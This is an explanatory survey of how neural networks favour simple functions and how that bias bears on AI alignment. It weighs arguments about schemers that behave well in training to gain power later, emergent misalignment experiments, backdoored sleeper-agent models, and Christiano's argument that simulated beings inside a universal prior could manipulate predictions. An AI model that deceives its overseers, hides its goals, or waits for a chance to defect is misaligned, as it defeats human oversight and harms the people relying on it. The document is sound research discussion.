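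Ordinary networks also have a fixed number of layers, so they can't carry out a short program that runs for a very long time. A measure that counts running time, like Levin's Kt, may describe their bias better than K does. The experiments support only a preference for functions that look regular by several rough measures.

### Small weights and short programs

A theorem from November 2026 gives a more direct link to K. Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly after each update, because it tends to improve predictions on new data. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly and can therefore run any program. Every weight has to be a multiple of some fixed number δ and lie within a fixed range. For such networks,

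(smallest sum of |weight|^p that computes f) / δ^p ~ K(f) / log2 K(f),

where p is at least 1. The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. If every non-zero weight is δ or −δ, the left-hand side is just the number of non-zero weights. For a function that takes a million bits to describe, the right-hand side is about 50,000.

The proof works in both directions:

1. **From weights to a program.** Suppose a network has n non-zero weights. After removing the unused units, one can write a program that lists these weights and simulates the network. Giving the position of each weight takes about log2 n bits, and giving its value takes only a few, so the program has roughly n log2 n bits.
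2. **From a program to weights.** One can store a program in the pattern of which weights are non-zero, then add a small circuit that reads the pattern and runs the program. There are about 2^78 ways to choose 10 non-zero weights out of 1,024, so each one stores nearly eight bits. In larger matrices each non-zero weight stores more, and the circuit becomes negligible compared with the program.

The theorem implies that weight decay can compress data almost as well as Solomonoff's prior would allow, if the penalty on large weights has the right strength for the task and training finds the best possible balance between that penalty and the error on the data. "Almost" again means that a ratio approaches 1. A 1% difference in a million-bit description is 10,000 bits, which changes a function's probability under a simplicity prior by a factor of 2^10,000. The theorem therefore doesn't determine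 which of two functions of similar complexity has the smaller weights.

It also concerns only the global optimum, the best possible settings, and doesn't show whether training reaches it. In Shaw and colleagues' test, standard training did not find the simple solution.

It also does not follow that random weights reproduce the universal prior. Musat proves a partial result against this for increasingly large looped networks with independently drawn weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network with small weights overall goes to zero. If the expected number settles at a finite value, almost none of the networks drawn ever output anything. The universal prior, by contrast, gives each short working program a fixed positive probability. Musat leaves open whether networks with many non-zero weights could still produce a sensible prior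 over functions.

One can't use the smallest possible weights directly as a prior either. If each function had a weight of 2^(−K/log2 K), a function with K = 1,000 would have a weight of about 2^-100. There are roughly 2^1,000 functions of that complexity, so their total weight would be about 2^900. The total keeps growing with K, as it did for weights of 2^-L without a prefix-free code.

### Putting a number on one trained network

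Developers would also like to measure how complex a particular trained network is. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' task complexity doesn't measure this, because it leaves out the information needed to specify the trained weights. One alternative is local volume, which is the probability that randomly drawn weights would land in the region around the trained weights where the network behaves in nearly the same way. If that probability is v, specifying the region takes about log2(1/v) bits. Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose developed a way to estimate local volume in 2025.

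Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, and each must stay within a particular 1% of its range to preserve the network's behaviour. Specifying these intervals takes 6,644 bits. If 900 of the weights can instead take any value, it takes only 664 bits. A network with a huge number of parameters can therefore have a short description.

The volume of weights that produce a given behaviour depends on how closely the behaviour has to match. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how fast this volume shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter. For example, if a single weight w ranges from −1 to 1 and the error is w², the error is below ε for a fraction ε^(1/2) of the range. If the error is w⁴, the fraction is ε^(1/4). With ε at 1 in 10,000, these fractions are 1% and 10%, so specifying w to within the tolerance takes 6.6 bits and 3.3 bits respectively. The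 exponent, here 1/2 or 1/4, is the local learning coefficient, λ. A lower λ means that the weights need less precision, which counts as lower complexity in the theory.

For a Bayesian learner with n examples, the total cost of a region is approximately

n × (average loss) + λ ln n,

measured in nats. This resembles a two-part code, with the misfit in the first term and the complexity in the second. As n grows, the misfit matters more, and the learner can switch suddenly from a simple solution to a more accurate, complicated one.

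Local volume and λ both measure length in a language set by the network's design, so neither estimates K. Shaw and colleagues built their codes to avoid this limitation. They store a program in trainable inputs at the start of a transformer's context, and the other weights act as an interpreter. The code gives these weights the same length as the program, which guarantees a short code for every short program that fits the network's limits on time and memory. But the guarantee formally covers only weights constructed this way, and emulating a general-purpose computer step by step wastes a transformer's ability to compute in parallel. Shaw and colleagues therefore recommend more flexible codes, whose guarantees still hold only up to a constant.

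### When training prefers a simpler, worse policy

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends singular learning theory to reinforcement learning. It replaces loss with regret, the difference between the best possible average reward and the policy's own. After n episodes, the theory favours policies for which n × regret + λ ln n is roughly lowest, where λ measures the policy's complexity. It can therefore favour a simpler policy over one with lower regret.

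Suppose the simpler policy's regret is 0.1 higher and its λ is 20 lower. After 1,000 episodes, the extra regret counts 100 nats against the simpler policy and the lower λ counts 138 nats for it, so the learner strongly favours it. After 2,000 episodes, the figures are 200 and 152, and the learner favours the policy with lower regret. The switch comes at about 1,460 episodes. More experience has the same effect here as a weaker KL penalty, because both make reward count for more relative to the prior.

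The researchers tested this with a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In the run they describe in most detail, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and placed randomly in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the top-left region but passed through the cheese on the way if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimated λ rose sharply. Across 25 runs, the estimate for the first policy was about 28.4, so making the tolerance ten times stricter would take about 94 more bits.

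The theorem is about an ideal Bayesian learner, and its relationship to SGD remains unproven. The experiment shows that a real training run can go through the predicted stages in a very small world. It also shows that λ doesn't depend only on behaviour. Once the mouse was going straight to the cheese, the estimate of λ slowly fell although the policy hardly changed, because the network was still changing how its weights represented that policy.

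### From a simple function to a plan

People have applied these results to AI plans by extending them from simple functions to simple actions. *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?* imagines someone asking a future version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for a story. Siri could copy one from the internet or kidnap a great author and force them to write one. The post predicts that Siri would copy a story, because the instructions for doing so are much shorter. It acknowledges that the argument is hard to make precise, since the instruction "tell me a story" could lead to either action and is the same length in both cases.

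The experiments measure the simplicity of the whole function from inputs to outputs, but the prediction is about a single output. A short rule such as "do whatever will get the best story" might lead the assistant to copy a story for most requests and kidnap someone for one. A rule of always copying may be longer or shorter than that, depending on how much the assistant needs to know to find good stories. A commenter also raised the problem that a short plan could create a capable planner. Building a new agent can be simple even when what the agent would do is complicated to explain.

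A simple function isn't necessarily the intended one. Yang and colleagues describe worked solutions in which a visible intermediate result happens to equal the final answer throughout training. Copying that result is a shorter rule than solving the problem, but it fails when the two values differ. Arguments about schemers, models that behave well in training to gain power later, also depend on which simple function training selects.

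There is a formal connection between functions and plans, but it is weak. If a network always gives the same output f(x) to a prompt x, then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(f) + K(x) + a constant,

because a program can contain the function and the prompt and run one on the other. For a model like Olmo3-32B, the obvious upper limit on K(f) is the 500 billion bits that its weights take up. Nearly every plan that anyone might write is shorter than that, so the inequality excludes almost nothing. Even a small K(f) would leave room for a million-move plan like the Tower of Hanoi solution.

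When a network chooses its actions at random, a simple function may not favour any particular plan. A policy that gives every action the same probability is about as simple as a policy can be, and it makes all 40-step plans equally likely. Comparing two plans requires the probabilities that the trained network gives them in a particular context, and its weight norm, local volume and λ don't provide those probabilities.

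## Weighing an AI's possible goals by simplicity

A simplicity prior can also cover the goals that training might give a model. The best-known argument of this kind is about schemers, models that behave well in training to gain power later. A schemer and a model that has the goals its developers intended can give the same answers throughout training, so the training data doesn't determine which one emerges. That depends on training's inductive biases, its tendencies to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. If these biases favour simple goals, and schemers can have simpler goals than the intended ones, training may tend to produce schemers.

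### Hubinger's argument

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger made this case in a talk. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, assumes that training is so demanding that a successful model has to understand exactly what its developers want. He treats a model as three parts:

length of the model ≈ length of its world model + length of its optimiser + length of its goal.

The optimiser is whatever procedure the model uses to find ways of reaching its goal. Every successful model needs about the same world model and optimiser, so the comparison comes down to the goal. Hubinger compares three kinds of model to three people who follow the Bible:

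1. **An internally aligned model** wants the same things as its developers, as Jesus wants the same things as God in Christian belief. Its goal has to spell out the whole training objective.
2. **A corrigibly aligned model** wants to find out what its developers want and do that, as Martin Luther studied the Bible to learn what to do. Its goal needs only a reliable pointer to the right source.
3. **A deceptively aligned model**, or schemer, obeys because of what it expects to gain later, like Blaise Pascal, who argued that believing in God was a good bet. Its goal can be anything long-term, such as having gold coins for ever.

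The schemer's goal can stay short however complicated the training objective becomes, so Hubinger expects the schemer to be the simplest model once the objective is complicated enough. He doesn't know how much simpler it would be. He suggests that a 10-bit gap might be easy to close, while a 10,000-bit gap might require a fundamentally different way of training.

If the prior is 2^(−L), a goal that is 20 bits shorter is about a million times as probable. But if training favours simplicity only weakly, with a weight of 2^(−0.01L), the same 20 bits change the odds by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15. That would raise an even chance of a schemer to about 53%. An estimate therefore needs both the number of bits saved and the strength of training's preference for each bit saved. The experiments with random weights measured that strength for whole functions in small networks, not for goals in large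 ones.

The argument also assumes that training ends with the same simple solution whatever route it takes. Hubinger leaned slightly towards this view. If the route does matter, he separately argues that extending a model's existing goals into the distant future may be easier than correcting them, but that argument doesn't depend on description length.

### What makes a goal simple

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans and understands its own situation, but simplicity contributes little to that estimate.

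One difficulty is that "simple" has several meanings. Carlsmith measures "re-writing simplicity" by the length of a program, in a language like Python, that does what the network does. This is close to Kolmogorov complexity and also depends on the choice of language. "Parameter simplicity" is measured by how many of the network's parameters an algorithm takes up. This notion is vaguer, but it offers a reason why training might favor simpler goals, since a goal that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them for earning reward.

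People also sometimes call an outcome simple just because it is probable. Carlsmith's example is a murder in a town of 1,000 equally suspicious people. "The murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", because more people fit it. If "schemers are simple" means only that training is likely to produce a schemer, it can't also be a reason to expect one.

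Carlsmith points out that one explanation for networks' preference for simple functions doesn't carry over to goals. A learner that expects simple patterns does well because real-world patterns tend to be simple. But unless some form of moral realism is true, there are no correct goals to discover, so preferring simple ones brings no such benefit. Training could still favour simple goals through a general bias towards simplicity, much as a person might prefer a simple moral theory without believing that any moral theory is true.

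### How many bits the intended goal costs

The argument relies heavily on an older claim that human values take many bits to specify. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a machine that grants wishes literally. Someone who wants their mother rescued from a burning building asks for her to be far away from it, and the machine grants the wish with an explosion that throws her body clear. Adding "alive" to the wish rules out that outcome but allows many other bad ones. A safe wish would have to cover nearly everything the person cares about.

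Carlsmith estimates an upper limit on how many parameters a schemer could save by leaving out a goal like honesty. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters on average. Even if a schemer's goal needs only one parameter, it saves at most 999,999, or about a millionth of the model.

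The real saving should be much smaller, because a schemer also needs these concepts. It can't convincingly pretend to be honest without knowing what honesty is. The relevant quantity is therefore the conditional complexity

K(goal given the world model),

which leaves out everything the model has to know anyway. If the world model already contains the right concept, the goal only has to point to it.

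To estimate how many parameters a model needs to point to a goal, Carlsmith imagines that its world model contains 2^50 concepts, about 10^15. A 50-bit address is enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, pointing to the intended goal takes at most about 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest schemer's goal, which is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

The small saving in length from a simpler goal is reassuring only if training's preference for simplicity is weak. Under a prior of 2^-L, where L is length in bits, a goal that is 50 bits shorter is favored by 2^50, or about 10^15 to 1, whatever the size of the model. With a weight of 2^(−0.01L), the odds are only 1.4 to 1. The pointing argument reduces the saving from perhaps a million parameters to a few dozen, but a few dozen bits still matter if each one halves the probability.

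A complex concept may also be as easy to point to as a simple one. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. A model may need many more parameters to represent wabi-sabi, but the instruction "pursue that" could be the same length for both. The lengths would differ if the model stored its concepts in order of complexity. If pleasure were at position 15 and wabi-sabi at position 125,355, writing their positions in binary would take 4 bits and 17 bits. Nobody knows whether networks store concepts in anything like this order.

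Training could also make some goals easier to point to than others. If it selected the simplest long-term goal, it might produce a model whose goal is to maximise hydrogen, even if every training task was about gold coins. Carlsmith finds this implausible and expects a model's goals to have more to do with its training. But if being prominent in training makes a goal easier to point to, this also applies to the developers' intended goal and the reward, which are both especially prominent.

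A strong preference for simplicity would also undermine one motive for scheming. In the usual story, a schemer plays along so that training won't change its goal. If training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones however the model behaves, playing along doesn't protect the goal.

Hubinger worries that a pointer may point to the wrong thing. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a short and usually reliable pointer to its mother, but the pointer fails if a person hatched the egg. Similarly, a model might learn to do whatever a particular person says, or whatever a particular computer contains. If eight such targets fit the training data equally well and have addresses of equal length, singling out the intended one takes three more bits, which the data doesn't supply. The model may therefore learn the wrong goal, but a slightly wrong goal doesn't necessarily make it a schemer.

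### Separating people's goals from their errors

Before a model can point to what people want, it has to work out what that is. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour and a simplicity prior are not enough to do this. They describe a person as a reward function R, for what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π, mistakes included. An observer can learn at most the policy π = p(R). Someone who plays badly and loses a game of chess may have wanted to win and made a mistake, or may have wanted to play exactly those moves.

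Some absurd explanations fit any behaviour:

- The person is perfectly rational and wants only to do whatever π does.
- The person is perfectly irrational, always choosing the worst option, and wants to do anything except what π does.
- The person wants nothing and follows π automatically.

Each of these takes a program for π plus a few fixed instructions. The true explanation also contains a program for π, because one can run p on R. Therefore

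K(absurd explanation) ≤ K(p, R) + a constant,

and a simplicity prior can't make the absurd explanations much less probable than the true one. The true one may even be longer, since it also has to distinguish what the person wanted from what they got wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, for example about the conditions in which people tend to choose well.

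Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, replied in 2019 that by a similar argument, physicists couldn't separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions, because one could put all the information into either. Since simplicity seems to help in physics, he thought it might be enough for preferences too. The analogy doesn't remove the problem that reversing every want and having the planner pursue the opposite of its reward gives exactly the same behaviour, with a description of almost the same length.

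Language models also learn from what people say about their wants and mistakes. Such statements are themselves behaviour, and taking "I blundered" at face value is a normative assumption. But nearly everyone who writes about people makes that assumption, so a model that predicts their writing has to represent it. Given that representation, a short description can be enough to pick out the right concept, although the shortness doesn't make the concept right.

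### The extra computation a schemer needs

A schemer has to work out that it should pursue the developers' objective for now to get its gold coins later. Hubinger accepts that this makes schemers slower, but argues that it doesn't make them more complex, because the model can derive the conclusion from its world model each time without storing it in its weights. Carlsmith is less sure, because reasoning about when to play along and when to defect might need parameters of its own.

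A schemer's extra running time alone does little to offset the advantage of a shorter program. Levin's Kt adds only the logarithm of running time to a program's length, so running 1% longer adds 0.014 bits. A schemer whose program was 20 bits shorter would have to run about a million times as long as a sincere model to lose that advantage. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues against Hubinger that a combined preference for speed and simplicity would probably disfavour schemers. With a penalty as mild as Kt's, this would require the schemer's reasoning to make its program longer as well as slower.

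Hubinger expects developers to avoid strong speed penalties because they make models worse. His evidence is an experiment with language models trained to translate. The smallest models that fitted the training data almost perfectly did worst on new data. This evidence is indirect because the experiment varied the size of the network's internal representation, not the time it spent on each answer.

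Losing reward could matter far more than losing time. In the theory by Elliott and colleagues, a policy's regret counts against it in every episode. If the schemer's extra reasoning lowers its average reward by 0.001, the penalty after a million episodes is 1,000 nats, or about 1,400 bits, which is many times Carlsmith's 50. But the theory describes an ideal learner, and the penalty disappears if the reasoning is quick enough to leave the schemer's reward unchanged.

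Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantages of this reasoning substantially outweigh the benefits of a simpler goal. He suggests that developers could increase these disadvantages by putting models under more time pressure, making them reason in text that people can read, or making real chances to escape harder to distinguish from traps.

### Counting schemers

One can also argue for expecting schemers without measuring the length of any goal. Many different long-term goals would motivate a model to behave well in training, while a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do equally well. Since there are more possible schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, the argument goes, training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers the weaker claim that the many ways to become a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously unless something about training rules it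 out.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that neural networks can't generalise. They consider a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, so the examples leave 99,999,008 answers undetermined, and each could be any of 19,999 numbers. Nearly all of the roughly 10^430,096,561 functions that fit the examples get almost all the other problems wrong, yet trained networks do generalise to new ones.

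Another experiment that Belrose and Pope describe shows that the networks can fail on new data. Researchers rewarded networks for doing badly on it, and the resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on a test where guessing scores 50%. Networks trained the ordinary way scored 98.5%, even though many of the bad solutions were close by. Belrose and Pope conclude that one can't treat all possible outcomes of training as equally likely, and they put the probability of schemers arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

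In the comments, Carlsmith answers with an analogy. Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without knowing Bob's tastes, one should assign a substantial probability to his having gone to a Chinese restaurant. The city also has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, but learning that Bob recently went golfing wouldn't change that probability much. To rule out schemers, critics would need to identify what training prefers and show that schemers lack it. If training prefers simplicity, that leads back to the argument about simple goals.

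Hubinger answers, also in the comments, that one has to count programs under a simplicity prior. Suppose a general rule for addition takes 100 bits, while memorising the examples takes 200 bits and leaves 1,000 more free to determine the other answers. As with variants of a plan, the free bits don't affect the total weight. There are 2^1,000 ways to fill them, but each resulting program weighs only 2^-1,200, so together they weigh 2^-200. The general rule weighs 2^-100, which is 2^100 times as much. Counted this way, the argument correctly predicts generalisation.

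The same method can still favour schemers. Suppose the simplest aligned goal takes 30 bits to specify, "some long-term goal" takes 10, and picking out a particular long-term goal takes another 25. The simplest schemer then takes 35 bits, so it is 32 times less probable than the aligned model. But if every way of filling in those 25 bits gives a goal that motivates scheming, the schemers have a combined weight of 2^-10, against 2^-30 for the aligned model, and the odds are again about a million to one in favour of scheming.

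Hubinger is right that this calculation doesn't repeat the mistake in the overfitting example, and Belrose and Pope are right that a bare count of functions or goals predicts nothing. The calculation needs evidence that l is less than a. If training makes the intended concept so prominent that pointing to it takes only 5 bits, the aligned model becomes 32 times as probable as all the schemers together. If instead only one in 1,000 ways of filling in the bits gives a goal that motivates scheming, the original million-to-one odds fall to about 1,000 to 1.

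Critics reply that a prior over programs is itself a substantial assumption, and that there is no reason to expect neural networks to follow it. Hubinger concedes that real inductive biases don't depend only on simplicity. He values the formal version because it prevents errors in reasoning, even though it can't show whether the assumptions are true.

Belrose and Pope also question whether models have a separate goal that could be made simpler. They think "goal" is mostly a way of summarising behaviour that a network has learned piece by piece. In their example, a hospital uses a language model to propose plans and a classifier to pick the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough proposals, the system might tell staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It wouldn't blackmail the hospital's managers, because there is no reason for the classifier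 to give such a plan an extreme score. Carlsmith accepts that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis for models whose goals are only summaries of their behaviour. But people do represent goals explicitly, as when someone buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York, and capable models might too.

They also argue that scheming requires a sudden change in behaviour in response to a subtle cue, whereas networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do. This objection is more promising than the count because it is about how networks learn. It isn't decisive, since a fixed goal can produce very different actions in different situations.

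Hubinger cites *Sleeper Agents*, an Anthropic study in which researchers trained models to misbehave when given a trigger. Further training removed the deceptive reasoning in small models but not in large ones. This is evidence that such behaviour can persist, but it is little evidence about whether training would produce the behaviour on its own, because the researchers put it there.

### Why narrow training can change behaviour everywhere

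More recent experiments compare solutions that training can reach. "Emergent misalignment" occurs when a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. It may, for example, express a wish to take over the world. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) asked why training doesn't produce a model that behaves badly only on the task it was trained on.

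Researchers trained a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data didn't confine the misalignment to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. When there was enough good advice to eliminate the broad misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

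Directly penalising KL divergence from the original chat model on non-medical questions did work. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The researchers could then compare a narrow solution with a general one in three set-ups. One added a single trained vector to the model's internal activity, and the other two used small sets of extra weights called adapters.

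1. **Norm and loss.** The researchers scaled each solution up and down and measured its loss on the medical examples. The general solution reached a lower loss, usually with a smaller norm (overall size of the trained weights).
2. **Noise.** They mixed random changes into the trained weights. The narrow solution's loss rose faster at every level of noise.
3. **Further training.** They removed the KL penalty from the narrow model and continued training. It became broadly misaligned.

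These results fit the idea that "give bad advice" is a simpler change than "give bad advice, but only about medicine". The robustness to noise also resembles the local volume discussed in the previous section, since weights that tolerate more noise take fewer bits to specify. But the general solution also fitted the data better, so simplicity may not fully explain the results.

One of the researchers suggests in the comments that the narrow model may sometimes fail to recognise a medical question. Suppose the general model gives each bad answer a probability of 50%, for an average loss of 1 bit. The narrow model gives 55% in 99 cases out of 100, but 2^-20 in the remaining case. Its average loss is about 1.05 bits, which is higher than the general model's even though it does better in 99% of cases. Another commenter doubts that models would often make this mistake.

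The general solution changed the weights less than the narrow solution did, but it changed the model's behaviour more. Its KL divergence from the original chat model was about twice as large, on both medical and general questions. A prior based on weight norm would therefore favour the general solution, while one based on KL divergence would favour the narrow solution.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the phenomenon more fragile than earlier work suggested. The researchers could induce broad misalignment, and at first a handful of good examples seemed to remove it almost immediately. Much of this rapid recovery came from differences in response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Superficial features of the data can therefore affect which solution looks easy, and a result from one dataset is weak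 evidence of a general preference for bad goals.

### Choosing among characters

If a pretrained model already contains a description of a bad character, training may only have to select it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. On their account, a model learns during pretraining to imitate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

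To predict the effect of a training example, one asks what sort of character would respond that way. Suppose a model is trained on bad medical answers. A character who is careless about everything has a prior probability of 2^-10, and one who is careless only about medicine has 2^-20. If both are equally likely to give those answers, the generally careless character stays about 1,000 times as probable, however many of them the model is trained on.

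This account explains why changing the prompt can prevent emergent misalignment. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, writing it is evidence that the model is following instructions rather than being malicious. Marks and colleagues report that models trained with such prompts don't become broadly misaligned. They also cite a study of OpenAI's GPT-4o that found an internal feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining data.

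The medical experiments fit this explanation less well. Good advice on other subjects should quickly make the generally careless character less probable, yet broad misalignment persisted when five-sixths of the examples gave good advice. Either the model adopted a more mixed character, or fine-tuning doesn't update the probabilities of characters as an ideal Bayesian would.

Under this model, the simplest goals to specify are those of familiar characters, though their descriptions may not be short in any other language. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, Claude wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in discussions of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think this came from writing about AI, since nothing in Claude's later training would reward it. The prompt practically asked for a secret goal, so the response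 is no evidence that Claude had one. It does illustrate how a schemer could be simple to specify after pretraining, because deceptive AIs are stock characters, but the same reasoning applies to helpful professionals.

Marks and colleagues argue from simplicity that training will probably reuse personas. A pretrained model can already imitate agents with many different goals, and developers mostly train for behaviour that some plausible character could show. Adapting an existing character should therefore be easier than building a new source of goals. They are unsure how complete this account is. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without existing characters, as it did in systems that learned chess from scratch. Much longer training may do the same in language models.

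One of their experiments shows preferences affecting text outside the Assistant's own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was about to flip a coin to choose between a harmless task and a dangerous one. When asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the corresponding pretrained model usually gave the two results about equal probability.

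### Goals that help themselves to be selected

The behavioural selection model compares goals by their effects during training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes it in terms of "cognitive patterns", the internal processes that drive what an AI does. Patterns whose actions lead training to keep them are more likely to influence the AI after deployment. Three kinds of pattern can do this about equally well:

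- **Fitness-seekers** want to be selected, or want something closely tied to it, such as reward.
- **Schemers** want something else in the long run and seek selection as a means to it.
- **Kludges** are collections of narrower drives, such as flattering users or exploiting known errors in tests, that together earn high reward.

Schemers, fitness-seekers and kludges can behave identically in training, so something else has to decide between them. Simplicity is one candidate. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that simplicity favours both schemers and fitness-seekers over kludges, because each has a single goal that applies everywhere. But a schemer also needs a rule for abandoning good behaviour when it stops serving the schemer's long-term goal. The AI never uses this rule in training, so the rule might disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

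This weakens Hubinger's argument even if human values take many bits to specify. "Get reward" may be about as short as "get gold coins for ever", and it doesn't require the extra reasoning. If both goals take 10 bits and the schemer's rule takes another 5, the fitness-seeker is 32 times as probable under a prior of 2^-L. Schemers could still be more probable as a group, because many more long-term goals are available to them.

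Fitness-seekers aren't necessarily safe. Redwood Research expects that developers could fairly easily notice a model that wants reward in its current episode, for example by honestly offering it control of its own reward in an isolated test. If they then train against that behaviour, they may instead get a schemer or a model that cares about keeping its influence. Such training can change the relative odds of different goals by far more than a difference of a few bits in description length would.

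The model leaves out ways that goals could change after selection. Its author thinks that an AI's reflection on its own goals might be the main influence on them, and expects that ideas AIs pass on to one another will also matter, as culture does for people.

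## Whether the simplest predictors contain planners with goals of their own

A simplicity prior over predictors may give a lot of weight to programs that contain planners, even when the task is only to predict. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that this makes the universal prior "malign". Some of the shortest programs that predict our observations may simulate a universe in which intelligent beings arise, and those beings may choose their predictions to influence us.

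*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a possible use for such a predictor. A person will spend a year thinking in a sealed room and then report their conclusions. Instead of waiting, people ask the predictor what the report will contain. If the answer comes from beings with goals of their own, people who act on it may be serving those goals.

### How the argument works

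Mark Xu explains the argument in more detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). It has five steps:

1. **The program is short.** A few simple rules can produce a very rich universe. One candidate is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours. The universal prior ignores running time, so the program can run until civilisations appear. It doesn't have to describe them.
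2. **The beings have a reason to care.** If their physics is simple, they can work out that their universe has a noticeable weight in the universal prior. What they do therefore affects the predictions of anyone who uses that prior. They might, for example, get someone in another universe to write a program that recreates them there.
3. **They look for an output channel.** The program also has to specify which part of the universe to print, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals. The beings can't see this instruction, but they can work out which instructions would be shortest and write to many of those places at once.
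4. **They look for users.** They study other universes to find important decisions that depend on the universal prior, especially where the users' programming language makes the beings' own universe short to describe.
5. **They predict accurately until a decision matters.** A wrong prediction would eliminate their program, so they save it for a moment when it gains them something.

Xu argues that switching from predicting well to acting against its user need not make a program longer, because the switch follows from the beings' goals and nobody has to write it in. The copies in Cohen and colleagues' proof about imitators, by contrast, needed extra bits for the switch.

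Xu uses an analogy to explain why the shortest program that produces our data would simulate another universe, odd as that may seem. In an imaginary version of Python, every letter or digit outside quotation marks has to appear ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and run it with the command "exec". If the new language had safety features that ordinary Python lacks, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass them.

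### Counting the bits

The beings' program competes with the intended one, which simulates our universe and reads the data from the user's sensor. Their lengths are roughly

intended = our physics and starting conditions + finding and reading the sensor,

malign = the beings' physics and starting conditions + the output channel + log2(1/chance that the beings try this) + picking out this user's data.

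Xu estimates that the beings' universe and output channel might take 16 bytes, or 128 bits, although his range runs from 10 to 1,000 bytes. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern, 2 for the output channel and 6 for the rules of the Game of Life. The rules take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes depending on the language, and Xu uses the lowest figure because the beings can concentrate on users whose language suits them. He guesses that this lets them ignore all but one in a million to one in a billion universes, which is worth 20 to 30 bits.

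The intended program could need many more bits to find the sensor than the beings need to choose among the decisions they want to influence. The program has to pick out one device on one planet, and then perhaps read the magnetisation of a moving hard drive.

Suppose our universe takes 200 bits to describe and the sensor another 400, so the intended program has 600 bits. The beings' universe and channel take 128. If they have a 1% chance of trying, that adds about 7 bits, and if they divide their efforts equally among 2^100 decisions, picking out ours adds 100. The malign program then has 235 bits and 2^365 times the weight of the intended one. But if the sensor took only 30 bits, the intended program would have 230 bits and 32 times the weight of the malign one.

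In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth explains why specifying the sensor might take so many bits. Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it is running on a computer that somebody built. Its data could have come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so it takes extra bits to explain why they come from a machine that makes decisions. The beings' program can leave out most of those bits, because the beings care only about decision-makers. Wyeth had been sceptical of Christiano's argument, and this point partly changed his mind.

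A critic in the discussion *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* suggests a harmless program that would get the same advantage. It would search possible worlds for data that matter to important decisions, and predict those data without involving any beings. The critic's best guesses, in bits, were:

| Step | Through the beings | Directly |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent beings arise | 18 | – |
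| The output hasn't started before they arrive | 18 | – |
| They guess a channel they can control | 40 | – |
| They decide to copy data that matter to others | 15 | – |
| They decide to manipulate the user | 5 | – |
| A program selects the important data | – | 30 |
| Total | 96 | 30 |

On these figures, the harmless program has 2^66 times the weight. But the critic's ranges were wide, from 18 to 150 bits for guessing the channel and from 18 to 100 for the harmless program. Christiano disagreed with the result because he thought "an important decision" would be harder to specify than some conspicuous signal the beings could create, such as a pattern in the highest-energy events in their universe. He also found it surprising that the critic's 20 bits for the two decisions gave the beings only about a one in a million chance of deciding to do all this.

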